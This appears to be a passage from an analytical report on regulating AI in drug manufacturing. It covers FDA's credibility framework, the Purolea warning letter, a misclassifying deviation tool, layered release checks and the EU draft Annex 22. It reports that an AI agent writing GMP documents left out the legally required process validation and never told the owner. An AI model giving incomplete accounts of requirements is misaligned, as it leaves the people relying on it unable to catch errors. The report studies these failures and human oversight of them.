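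Physical test particles can mislead too. Narhi and colleagues note that the commonly used polystyrene beads are the easiest to detect and do not look like the particles inspectors usually find. Real protein clumps would be better for some products, but they are too fragile to serve as lasting standards. A high score on a kit of beads is therefore weak evidence that a system can detect protein particles.

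Production conditions also differ from those in the laboratory. In slides from a 2024 Parenteral Drug Association conference (PDA, 2024), a manufacturer reported unexpectedly high false rejects in production, partly because materials varied. It needed data from about 30 batches to overcome them. *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection* (Pathak, 2025) describes a product at AstraZeneca for which machines mistook imperfections in the glass for contaminants.

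A new glass supplier could cause a network trained only on good vials to reject too many of them, because ordinary vials would start to look unusual. Rejecting good vials is safer than passing defective ones, but if managers respond by raising the threshold, more real defects will get through. A fading lamp is more immediately dangerous because it can reduce the contrast between a particle and the liquid. Companies should therefore repeat the test on defective vials after any change to the glass, the lighting or the threshold.

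### FDA's seven steps

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a general way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs. It is not binding. FDA's website still marked it as a draft in June 2026, as did a government listing of FDA guidance in July.

One of FDA's two examples is a vial-filling line for an injectable medicine called Drug B. The manufacturer wants an AI to check the fill level of every vial from images. FDA works through only the first three steps for this example, so the entries for steps 4 to 7 below are illustrations.

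| Step | What the company does | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the question | Do the vials meet the fill volume specification? |
| 2 | Defines the model's role and the other evidence | AI checks every vial; staff measure the volume in a sample from each batch |
| 3 | Assesses the model's risk | Low influence, high consequence, medium risk |
| 4 | Plans how to show that the model is credible | Test it on vials from batches not used in training |
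| 5 | Carries out the plan | Compare the AI's results with measured volumes |
| 6 | Documents the results and any departures from the plan | Report error rates and explain any excluded vials |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate | Accept it, improve it or restrict its use |

Step 3, which rates the model's risk, has the most effect on the other steps. The rating depends on the model's influence, which is the weight of its output relative to other evidence, and on the consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. FDA rates the consequence as high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch before release, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium. If the AI's output were the only evidence, its influence and risk would both be high.

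High-risk models need stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation. For all models, FDA wants confidence intervals for performance estimates and test data that are independent of the training data. If a person acts on the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together, which would expose a reviewer who approves too many vials the model rejected.

If the model is not credible enough at step 7, the company can collect more data, test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the proposed use. It can also add other evidence to reduce the model's influence. After approval, the company should keep monitoring the model and repeat some of the steps if a change affects its performance.

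### Does the release test justify a lower risk rating?

Whether FDA's low influence rating is justified depends on how the filling line fails. If a pump wears out and underfills all 50,000 vials in a batch by 10%, measuring ten vials would reveal the fault even if the AI missed it in every vial. The measurement is also a diverse layer if staff weigh the contents or draw them into a syringe, because neither method depends on the camera. The low rating is justified for this fault.

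If a filling needle clogs briefly and underfills 50 of 50,000 vials, a sample of ten has only about a 1% chance of including one. If foam on the liquid hides the low level from the AI, the underfilled vials will probably reach patients. The AI is nearly the only protection against this fault, so its influence is high. Because the consequence of missing the fault is also high, the AI's risk should be high.

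One defence of FDA's rating is that the AI may add to existing controls. If the manufacturer previously relied on its filling controls and the sample, patients are no worse off if the AI misses a few vials. This holds only while the older controls stay in place, and a manufacturer that inspects every vial may be tempted to service the pumps less often or drop another check.

Letting companies reduce the model's influence at step 7 creates a similar weakness. A company whose model performs poorly could add a small release test and claim a lower risk rating, even though the test would catch almost no isolated defects. FDA could fix this in the final guidance by asking companies to rate influence separately for faults that affect a whole batch and faults that affect a few vials. A manufacturer that wants the lower rating for both could weigh every vial, as long as the same scale doesn't also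 control the filling pump.

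## Purolea Cosmetics Lab, 2026: AI agents in place of a quality unit

A company that weighs every vial still needs someone to decide what a vial should weigh. In a US medicine plant, the quality unit has to approve that figure, along with the procedures and records built around it. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, had AI agents write such documents, and nobody reviewed them. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

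The main source is FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter sent to the company's owner on 2 April. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* calls it the first letter from FDA's drug centre to cite AI as a contributing factor in a finding that a finished medicine was adulterated. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) says earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device.

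### What the inspectors found

FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. The owner told investigators she used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA's rules. The agents created product specifications, procedures and master production records, the templates for each batch's record. The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without validating the process that made them. When they told the owner that the law required validation, she said she hadn't known, because the AI agent had never told her.

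FDA does not name the agent in the published letter or reproduce the owner's instructions to it. The agent may have given a wrong answer, or the owner may never have asked the right question. The lawyer Kalie Richardson, interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the documents "completely inaccurate", but FDA lists no specific errors in them and instead cites the firm for failing to review them.

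Investigators also saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter at the plant, and a loading door that exposed the production area to the outdoors when open. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It accepted suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Some ingredients were at high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings in other products. The quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

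AI does not explain most of these problems. Accurate procedures would not have kept the insects out, and a company that does not review batch records can break good procedures without noticing. AI may be connected to the missing microbial tests, because staff would have had no instruction to run them if the AI-written specifications omitted them. FDA does not say whether the specifications omitted them.

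Companies have also been this ignorant of the rules without AI. Two months earlier, FDA's *Bio-Medical Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Corporation* (2026) described a Houston company that made a product meant to be sterile without clean rooms, using filling lines that lay on a dirty floor. The company admitted that it did not adequately understand GMP. FDA's account of its sterility failures does not involve AI.

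Purolea stopped making drugs, but unexpired products were still in distribution. FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications. FDA reported no injuries.

### The rules that applied

FDA relied on existing regulations and did not need a rule about AI. These regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They set up several layers of protection, and FDA found failures in all of the layers below.

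| Layer | Regulation | What FDA found at Purolea |
|---|---|---|
| The quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Nobody reviewed the AI-written documents |
| Written procedures must be designed to assure quality, and the quality unit must approve them | 21 CFR 211.100(a) | Inadequate process controls and no process validation |
| The company tests its ingredients | 21 CFR 211.84 | Inadequate tests and unverified supplier certificates |
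| The company tests each batch for harmful microbes where necessary | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | No such tests before release |
| The quality unit reviews production records | 21 CFR 211.22(a) | It did not ensure that anyone reviewed them before release |

The adulteration law makes these rules enforceable, and FDA applied two of its clauses to Purolea. Under the first clause of the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* that it applied, a drug is adulterated if its maker's methods, facilities or controls do not conform to current GMP. The other clause covers drugs made in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated them.

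The owner's excuse shows how easy it is to miss a requirement in the text. FDA cites section 211.100 for the duty to validate a process, but the section does not contain the word "validation". It requires procedures "designed to assure" that drugs have the quality claimed for them. Section 211.110 separately requires companies to validate the performance of processes that could cause variation in the product. Someone trained in GMP knows what FDA expects from these phrases, but a person who has only an AI's summary of the rules may not realise that anything is missing.

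eCFR also contains a rule that FDA did not cite in the letter but that fits the case. One person must prepare and sign a master production record, and a second must independently check and sign it. An AI can supply the draft, but the rule still calls for two people.

### Why the quality unit is separate

Production managers are under pressure to meet schedules and save money, which gives them reasons to accept a doubtful batch or a convenient procedure. A separate quality unit can refuse without being held responsible for the delay. In its 2006 guidance, *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations*, FDA says it normally expects the quality unit to stay independent of manufacturing and product development.

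A very small company may not have enough people to keep production and quality work separate. The guidance allows one person to do both "in very limited circumstances", and recommends that another qualified person, not involved in production, periodically review the quality work. According to BioPharm International's *Manufacturing Quality Systems Guidance Spurs Improvement*, FDA added the exception to the final version after using the same words in a draft about early clinical trials. Joe Famulare, then a senior FDA compliance official, said the agency wanted a balance, since the rules emphasise a separate unit.

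The AI agent at Purolea had no bonus or delivery date, but that did not make it an outsider who could fill this gap. It wrote the procedures and was apparently also the owner's only source on whether they were sufficient. If it left out a legal requirement when writing them, it could leave out the same requirement, for the same reason, when the owner asked whether they were complete.

As an invented example, suppose an agent omits a legal requirement from one set of documents in 20, and a qualified reviewer who works from the regulations misses such an omission one time in ten. About one set in 200 would then go into use with a gap. If the owner instead asks the same agent to confirm its own work, the figure could stay close to one in 20. A differently worded question might well prompt the agent to mention the requirement, but the owner would have to know enough to ask it.

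A second AI model would add some diversity, but less than it appears to if both models learned from the same public documents. A human signature can be just as weak a check. Richardson told Eglovitch that apparently nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. If the owner had read and signed every document, she would have had evidence of a review, but she probably still would not have known about process validation.

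The regulations in eCFR require staff and outside consultants to have the education, training or experience for their jobs, and the company must record the consultants' qualifications. FDA did not apply the consultant rule to the AI agent, but it recommended that Purolea hire a qualified human consultant before resuming production.

### Does a person have to clear every output?

If Purolea restarts and uses AI for GMP work, FDA requires an authorised member of the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". In May 2026, Michael Davis, the acting head of FDA's drug centre, said that manufacturers in general can legitimately use AI as an aid, but that an expert must clear its output before anyone acts on it. He added that FDA would treat over-reliance, meaning the use of AI as a substitute for expert judgement or quality oversight, as a GMP violation.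 National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his statement from the trade publication Inside Health Policy.

In its National Law Review article, the law firm Epstein Becker Green asks how much review is enough and argues that FDA could encourage innovation by letting companies review less as they validate a tool's reliability. Without clear rules, quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have a strong reason to keep checking everything, which would cancel much of the time the tool saves.

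Existing regulations give this argument some support. Section 211.68 in the eCFR requires companies to check the records and data going into and out of a computer, and the amount of checking depends on the system's "complexity and reliability". It also lets automated equipment replace one of the two people who would otherwise perform and check certain tasks, such as weighing ingredients or calculating yield, but one person must still verify that the equipment did the job properly.

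FDA's demand adds little for procedures and specifications. The quality unit already has to approve those written by people, and section 211.22 has no exception for a reliable author. The demand is hard to apply literally to other AI outputs. Nobody could separately clear an inspection system's result for each of 500,000 vials, and FDA's own draft guidance on AI credibility describes a model that checks the fill level of every vial while staff measure only a sample. FDA may have meant only outputs like procedures and specifications, since those are the letter's examples, but Davis's phrase "CGMP activities" could cover much more.

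Reducing document review once an AI has proved reliable is also difficult in practice. Suppose an AI drafts 200 procedures a year. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contain a serious error, expert reviewers would have to check about 300 drafts carefully, a year and a half of output, and find no serious errors. A new version of the model would weaken that evidence. By contrast, a manufacturer can test a vial inspection system on hundreds of known defects in a day. The lawyers' proposal is therefore more workable for repetitive tasks than for writing procedures.

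Another approach bases the amount of review on the harm an error could do. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), by a quality manager at Takeda and the head of a software company, suggests a lighter review for an outline of a training course than for a master production record. For important documents, it recommends the following steps:

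1. Define which tasks the AI may do.
2. Collect the approved sources, such as specifications and validation reports, before drafting.
3. Have an expert compare the draft with those sources and with how the plant actually works.
4. Send it to the quality unit for approval.
5. Keep the sources, the evidence of review and the approval history.

The second step would have been the most useful one at Purolea, because anyone trying to collect a validation report would have found that none existed. It also gives the expert something besides the AI's own text to check the draft against. A fluent draft can describe a generic mixing step that does not match the plant's equipment, or leave out a check without any obvious gap. The expert should still read the regulations, since a company's approved sources can omit the same things the draft does.

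Lawyers differ on how much the case changes. James Boiani, also of Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace it was "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved", since FDA has often cited companies for a quality unit that fails to oversee production. He thought the cause was new, because the company had replaced people with software. Richardson told Eglovitch that she did not think FDA objected to drafting with AI. The letter is consistent with both views. FDA applied old rules in it, and would probably have been almost as severe if the owner had copied her procedures from a website.

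Detailed guidance may take a while. In December 2025, before the letter, experts at a legal conference asked FDA to clarify its position on AI that companies use to make a product but don't include in it (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach*). Vernessa Pollard of the law firm DLA Piper told BioSpace that she expects guidance on AI in GMP, or for particular products, within one to two years. At the end of July 2026, BioPharm International was still using Purolea as its only enforcement example.

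Epstein Becker Green suggests in the National Law Review that FDA could instead assess AI tools through a voluntary programme, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same tool. FDA has approved a few products used in GMP work, notably reagents that detect bacterial toxins. But an AI tool that performs well in a general assessment may perform badly at a particular plant.

### An error that appeared only in the trend

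A case from Europe shows how this can happen even when the quality team approves every output. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes it in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online. The case rests on his account alone, and he does not name his client or give any figures.

The client had built an AI tool to classify deviations from set procedures. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it some questions, and proposed a risk rating and corrective actions. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that no deviation at one site had been rated high-risk.

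The tool was trained on a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it did not find them, even to some deviations that should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

Richardson had suggested that manufacturers use a closed system so that they know what sources an AI draws on. Bhandari's client could find out exactly what its tool had learned from, but this helped only once someone thought to check.

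A simple calculation shows why the trend was so informative. Suppose 15% of deviations are normally high risk. If a site reports n deviations, the chance that none is high risk is

0.85ⁿ

This probability is 85% for a single deviation, so one medium rating is no reason for suspicion. It falls to about 4% for 20 deviations in a row and about 1 in 17,000 for 60. There could still be an innocent explanation. If only 3% of deviations at a packaging site are truly high risk, 60 in a row without one would happen about 16% of the time. Someone therefore has to reread the incidents before concluding that the tool is at fault.

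How deviations are grouped also matters. Suppose the company has five sites with 60 deviations each, and the tool works properly at four of them but rates nothing as high risk at the fifth. Across the company, 36 of 300 deviations are rated high risk, or 12% instead of the usual 15%, which could plausibly be chance. US rules require manufacturers to evaluate each drug's quality standards at least once a year, using records from a representative number of batches. A review organised only by product could miss an error that affects one site, and an annual review could leave serious deviations under-investigated for as long as a year.

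Trend review has blind spots of its own.

| Error by the tool | Review of each output | Review of trends |
|---|---|---|
| Rates one serious deviation as low risk | Can catch it | Probably misses it |
| Rates every deviation at one site too low | May approve each one | Can catch it if someone groups results by site |
| Rates deviations too low everywhere, from its first day | May approve each one | Misses it without an outside comparison |

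To check for the last kind of error, the company can compare the tool's ratings with the ratings people gave before the company started using it. It can also have an experienced person rate a sample of incidents without seeing the tool's answers, which avoids automation bias. If 15% of incidents are high risk, a random sample of 30 has a 99% chance of including at least one high-risk incident.

### Combining checks at batch release

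Batch release also involves many similar decisions and a few serious errors. A manufacturer could combine fixed rules, AI anomaly detection and a human decision to catch different kinds of error. The arrangement below is a hypothetical example based on the US rules.

First, a conventional program checks everything that has a definite answer. It confirms that all entries and signatures are present, the yield is within limits and the test results meet the specification. It can also compare the batch record with the separate log of equipment use and cleaning that the eCFR requires. That would show if someone signed for a mixing step while the mixer was disassembled for cleaning. If the program finds a problem, it blocks the batch until someone resolves it.

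Next, an AI model compares the batch with earlier ones and flags unusual combinations of readings that are individually within limits. For example, a batch might have dried faster than usual while using less heat. The comparison can't show whether this is harmful, so the model should flag the batch for a person and should not be able to approve it.

A member of the quality unit then makes the decision. eCFR's *Production record review* requires the unit to review every batch's records before release, so the reviewer can't look only at the batches the AI flagged.

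How the reviewer treats the other batches has a large effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 batches have a serious problem in their records, and the fixed rules catch 12. The AI flags 5 of the remaining 8 and also flags 49 good batches. The reviewer catches 90% of the problems in flagged batches. If the absence of a flag makes the reviewer careless, so that only 40% of the other problems come to light, then

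problems released = 5 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.3

If the reviewer catches 80% of the problems in unflagged batches, the total falls to 1.1. The whole difference comes from the three problem batches that both programs passed. The company could have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's flags, and have a second person recheck some of the unflagged batches. It should also track flags, overrides and later complaints by product, site and shift, because no single review will show that a model has stopped flagging one production line.

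All these checks can still fail for the same reason, because they all depend on the specification. The fixed rules compare the record with it, the AI learns from batches made to it, and the reviewer uses it to decide what is acceptable. If an AI agent wrote the specification and left out a test for microbes, every batch could pass without that test. The quality unit has to catch the omission when it approves the specification, so it needs someone who knows the regulations without having to ask the agent.

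## The draft EU rules on AI in medicine production (Annex 22)

FDA judged Purolea under regulations that date from 1978 and do not mention AI. In July 2025, European inspectors published Annex 22, a draft of rules specifically for AI in medicine production. It would let a trained model contribute to critical decisions, or make them, if its parameters are frozen and it always gives the same output for the same input. It would bar language models from those decisions, even with a person checking the output, but the inspectors have been reconsidering that exclusion since the draft was published.

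### Who wrote the draft and what force it has

EU legislation sets binding duties for medicine makers, and a guide called EudraLex Volume 4 explains how to meet them. Inspectors judge plants by the guide, so a company that departs from it must show that it meets the law some other way. Annex 11 of the guide covers computerised systems, and Annex 22 would add guidance for those that contain AI models.

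An inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators outside the EU. In the PharmTech article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) notes that the FDA and the British regulator took part as observers. He adds that companies exporting to the EU are expected to meet EU good manufacturing practice (GMP) wherever their plants are. According to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), the annex is meant for both the EU's GMP guide and PIC/S's own.

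### What the draft covers and what it excludes

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only static models with deterministic output. Models that keep learning during use, and models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft applies the same restriction to generative AI and large language models. Companies may use them for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure that the outputs suit the intended use.

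The inspectors give no reasons for these exclusions in the draft, but some are easy to see. A self-updating model soon differs from the version the company validated, and it could also reinforce its own mistakes. If a tablet inspection model learns from every tablet it accepts as an example of a good one, each crack it misses makes it more likely to accept other cracked tablets.

The case against probabilistic output is weaker. An inspector who tries to reproduce a decision may get a different answer, which makes an investigation harder. But Drapeau points out that medicine makers already validate variable processes, such as tests that use living cells, by measuring the variability and keeping it within limits. Randomness can even help when a model checks the same image more than once. A model that misses any given crack 5% of the time at random will miss it twice in a row only 0.25% of the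 time, while a deterministic model that misses a crack in an image will miss it every time it analyses that image. Determinism is also less useful when the input comes from a camera, because no two photographs of a tablet are identical, so a deterministic model can accept a tablet and then reject it a second later.

Drapeau thinks the randomness of a language model's output matters less than the other problems these models bring. The manufacturer may be unable to inspect the training data, the model's confidence may have little to do with whether it is right, and nobody can reliably reconstruct why it gave an answer. A supplier can also change the model without the manufacturer's involvement. Making the output repeatable would solve none of these problems, so they justify excluding language models better than the rule on probabilistic models, which the draft's wording implies is the reason.

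The draft doesn't list critical uses, so it is unclear which uses count as critical. Drapeau contrasts a model that finds and summarises old deviation reports for an investigator with one that determines the cause of a new deviation. Both might use the same software and records, but a mistake by the second is more likely to affect a decision about a batch. The draft also doesn't mention AI agents. Drapeau would classify them by the properties the draft defines, so an agent built on a language model would count as generative.

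The draft suits AI that inspects products better than AI that controls a process. Its glossary includes reinforcement learning, so a frozen controller like the one at the ENEOS column would probably fall within its scope if it ran a critical step in a medicine plant. But the suggested test metrics are for models that sort products into categories, and there is often no single correct valve setting against which to check a controller's choice. IFPMA (2026), a position paper from the international federation of drug makers, mentions a separate EMA draft from March 2024 on process models that could apply to those driven by AI.

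### The clauses applied to a tablet inspector

Suppose a camera photographs 60,000 tablets an hour and a frozen neural network rejects those with cracks, chips or stains. One tablet in 1,000 is defective. The system replaces people who watched the tablets pass on a belt, caught 85% of the defective ones and wrongly rejected 0.5% of the good ones.

Clause 4.3 requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The current Annex 11 already applies a similar principle to computers that replace manual work, and regulators have been revising that annex since EMA and PIC/S's *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022). To apply the clause, a company has to know how well its people performed, and Drapeau says most companies have never measured this.

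The choice of metric matters as much as the baseline. Accuracy, one of the metrics suggested in the draft, is the share of all decisions that are correct. For the people on the belt it is

0.001 × 85% + 0.999 × 99.5% ≈ 99.5%

A model that accepted every tablet would be right 99.9% of the time and would pass without catching any defects. The company therefore needs separate minimums for the share of defective tablets caught and the share of good tablets accepted. The draft also allows different criteria for different subgroups, such as types of defect, and makes a process expert responsible for setting the criteria before testing starts.

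**Independent test data (section 6).** The company must not test the model on data used to develop it. If it sets aside part of an existing collection for testing, the developers must never have had access to that part, and there must be no copies elsewhere. The rule also covers physical objects, so a new photograph of a cracked tablet from the training set generally can't be used to test the model. Staff who have seen the test data may not train the model. If the company is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

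The company must also record how many times it has used the test data. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers try ten inadequate versions, and luck affects each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The final report might show only the version that passed, but the record would show the other nine attempts.

Section 8 of the draft covers feature review. Independent test data can still share a flaw with the training data. Suppose the company photographed most of its cracked tablets on one afternoon, when sunlight left a bright patch on the belt. The model could learn to reject tablets near bright patches. If the test images came from the same collection, the model would do well on them too.

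Under section 8, the company has to record which features of an image contributed to each decision during testing, and someone has to review them before approving the results. One technique named in the draft, SHAP, estimates how much each feature adds to the model's score, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose the model gives these scores for the likelihood of a defect:

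| What the image contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 |
| Crack only | 0.3 |
| Bright patch only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

crack's contribution = ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.2

patch's contribution = ½ × [(0.7 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.6

The patch counts three times as much as the crack, so the reviewer should refuse to approve the model. Real images have thousands of pixels, so the software has to approximate this calculation. A reviewer who expects to see a crack may also read one into a vague heat map. The draft requires the review only during testing, so the review won't catch the problem if sunlight first reaches the belt after the model goes into service.

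**Confidence (section 9).** During testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each decision, where applicable. The company must set a confidence threshold so that the model decides only when suitable, and must consider having it mark very uncertain cases as "undecided".

Suppose 100 of 100,000 tablets are defective, and the model misses 5 of them when it has to decide every case. If it can mark tablets as undecided, 3 of those 5 fall into that category, along with 1,000 good tablets. If the machine discards everything undecided, 2 defective tablets get through and the company loses 1% of its output. If a person inspects the undecided tablets and catches 85% of the defects, about 2.5 defective tablets get through and the company keeps nearly all the good ones. Neither approach catches the 2 defective tablets that the model passed with high confidence. The draft does not require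 the company to check that confidence matches performance, for example that decisions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Without this check, the company can't know what its confidence threshold achieves.

**Change control and monitoring (section 10).** Before the model goes into service, the company must put it, its system and the whole process under change control. For any change, including one to the tablets, the company must assess whether to test the model again. A new coating that makes the tablets shinier would require this assessment even if nobody touched the software. The company must also be able to detect unauthorised changes to the model.

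Two further clauses deal with changes that nobody made deliberately. The company has to monitor the model's performance regularly, which for tablets means running some with known defects through the machine. It must also monitor whether the inputs still resemble those the model was tested on, using metrics of its choice. One widely used metric is the population stability index:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

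Suppose 20% of the test images were dark, 60% medium and 20% bright. A month later, as a lamp fades, the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The index is 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.07, or about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 is a major shift. The company can calculate the index continuously because it doesn't need to know which tablets are defective. The same kind of monitoring might have exposed the problem with the deviation tool that had learned from a sterile plant's reports, since a packaging site's reports use different words.

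But input monitoring won't detect a rare new defect. If a worn press starts to leave a hairline crack in ten tablets out of 100,000, the distribution of brightness barely changes. The test tablets won't reveal the defect either, because none of them has this kind of crack.

### Human review in exchange for less testing

Clause 3.3 applies when a model gives a person input for a decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The company must describe the person's responsibility as part of the model's intended use and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, it must keep records, and someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the model was tested. The revised documentation chapter that the European Commission put out for consultation at the same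 time would require such records to stay complete and readable throughout their life.

Drapeau describes this as an inverse relationship, in which the less a company can show about the model, the more it has to show about the human reviewer. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari says the human side is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

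The draft doesn't specify how much human review can make up for less testing, but the arithmetic for vial inspection gives an estimate. A model that misses none of 300 defective items probably has a miss rate below 1%, while one that misses none of 60 probably has a rate below 5%. To bring the 5% limit down to 1%, a reviewer would have to catch at least 80% of the defects the model misses. As with the vials, her general record can't establish that she does. The company would have to test her on errors the model actually made, and a lightly tested model has produced few of them.

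Reviewing every output is also impossible on a fast tablet line. Inspecting 60,000 tablets an hour at two seconds each would take about 33 people working without a break. One person could inspect the 1% that the model marks as undecided in about 20 minutes of each hour. That would be useful, but it would not justify less testing, since the person never sees the tablets that the model wrongly accepts with confidence. Relying on human review in exchange for less testing makes more sense for slow decisions, such as whether to investigate a batch, where the reviewer has time to look at the evidence.

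The word "consistent" is another weakness, because a reviewer who approves everything is also consistent. A company that checks only a reviewer's training certificates and signatures could meet the wording without learning whether she catches errors. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers notice specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

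Drapeau models the qualification of reviewers on a test that makers of sterile medicines already use. Staff run the filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine and check whether microbes grow in it. The result applies to the people, the room and the process together, so a good room can't compensate for poor technique. Drapeau would likewise qualify a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, and reassess the qualification if any of them changed.

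This principle is sound but could take a lot of work to follow. A company with 10 reviewers, 3 tools and 4 versions of each tool a year would have to qualify reviewers 120 times a year. If each qualification used 30 planted errors, the number needed to show that a reviewer misses at most one in ten, the company would have to prepare and score 3,600 reviews. It could reduce the work by reassessing reviewers only after updates that change the kinds of error a tool makes, but it would first have to find out which updates those are.

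### Automatic decisions and independence between layers

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply only where a person makes the decision and the company has cut back on testing. If the company tests its tablet model fully, the draft does not require anyone to review the model's decisions in operation. The draft refers to tasks that a model may "assist or automate", which implies that critical decisions can be fully automated. The FDA was stricter in this respect when it demanded that a person clear every output of an AI agent at Purolea, but it left room for language models to draft documents, a use the EU draft might prohibit. EU law separately requires a named expert, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch before release. That person would usually see a summary of the inspection results, not the individual tablets.

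For an automatic model, the draft's most important omission is a procedure for when monitoring finds a fault. No clause covers whether the line must stop, who takes over, or how far back the company must recheck its product. If staff test the model at the start of each eight-hour shift and a lamp fails just afterwards, the machine could process 480,000 tablets before the next test. General GMP rules on deviations would require an investigation, but a company would do better to decide in advance to keep all tablets on site until the machine passes its next test.

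The draft does not address independence between protection layers either. Section 6 requires test data and staff to be separate from development, which makes the test more trustworthy, but it does not stop a company from using the same camera, training images or supplier for two checks that are supposed to back each other up.

As a result, a company could comply with clause 4.3 and still make its product less safe. Suppose the people on the belt miss 15% of defects, and an older AI system on the packaging line misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 1.5% of defects get past both. The company replaces the people with the new model, which misses only 5%. But it trained both models on the same images, and the packaging system also misses 60% of the defects that the new model misses. Now 3% get past both:

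| First check | It misses | Packaging system then misses | Defects that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| New model | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The new model is three times better than the people it replaced, but twice as many defects reach patients. The inspectors could prevent this by requiring "no decrease" for the whole chain of checks as well as for the check the AI replaces.

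The draft's own checks also share a weakness. An expert describes the inputs the model should expect, including rare variations, and the company uses that description to choose the test data. If the expert doesn't know about the hairline crack from a worn press, the company will have no baseline for it, no test tablets that show it, and probably no drift metric that responds to it. All these checks could then miss the crack. Customer complaints and physical tests of tablet strength don't depend on the description, so they might reveal it.

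### What industry asked for and how regulators responded

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The engineering society ISPE objected to the restriction to deterministic, fixed models and wanted the annex to set out what regulators expect of self-updating and probabilistic models in critical uses instead of excluding them. At the meeting, industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the option to use language models in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". Regulators replied that they had no position yet. They also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, since many issues depend on context, and that companies remain responsible for complying.

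The draft has detailed sections on test data but none on training data, and many comments asked EMA to add a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, was asked about these comments in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said industry wanted guidance on how to show that training data are representative and properly controlled.

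Companies are held back by other concerns besides the exclusion. BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing* describes a 2026 survey of more than 400 research and manufacturing professionals by CRB, a company that builds medicine plants. Only 9% were scaling AI for many regulated manufacturing applications or already using it in most of them. Almost half named accuracy or quality as a major concern, and the next most common was insufficient validation standards. The survey covers AI of all kinds, so it doesn't measure demand for language models in critical work.

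Cuddy described the drafting group's main task as deciding whether to change the basis of the rules. The final rules might depend on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic. This would fit the ten principles for AI that EMA and FDA jointly published in January 2026. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a copy of FDA's announcement, lists "human-centric by design" and "risk-based approach" among them. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal article, describes the principles as a non-binding framework. They support human control of AI but are too general to settle which decisions a person has to make.

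An impact-based rule would be more logical, since both deterministic and probabilistic models can be harmless or do serious harm. But it would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can establish fairly quickly whether a model is frozen, while experts can easily disagree about whether a company has reduced a risk enough. Companies would also have an incentive to rate their own tools as low impact, much as they already do to overstate the independence of their protection layers.

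### Can guardrails contain a language model's errors?

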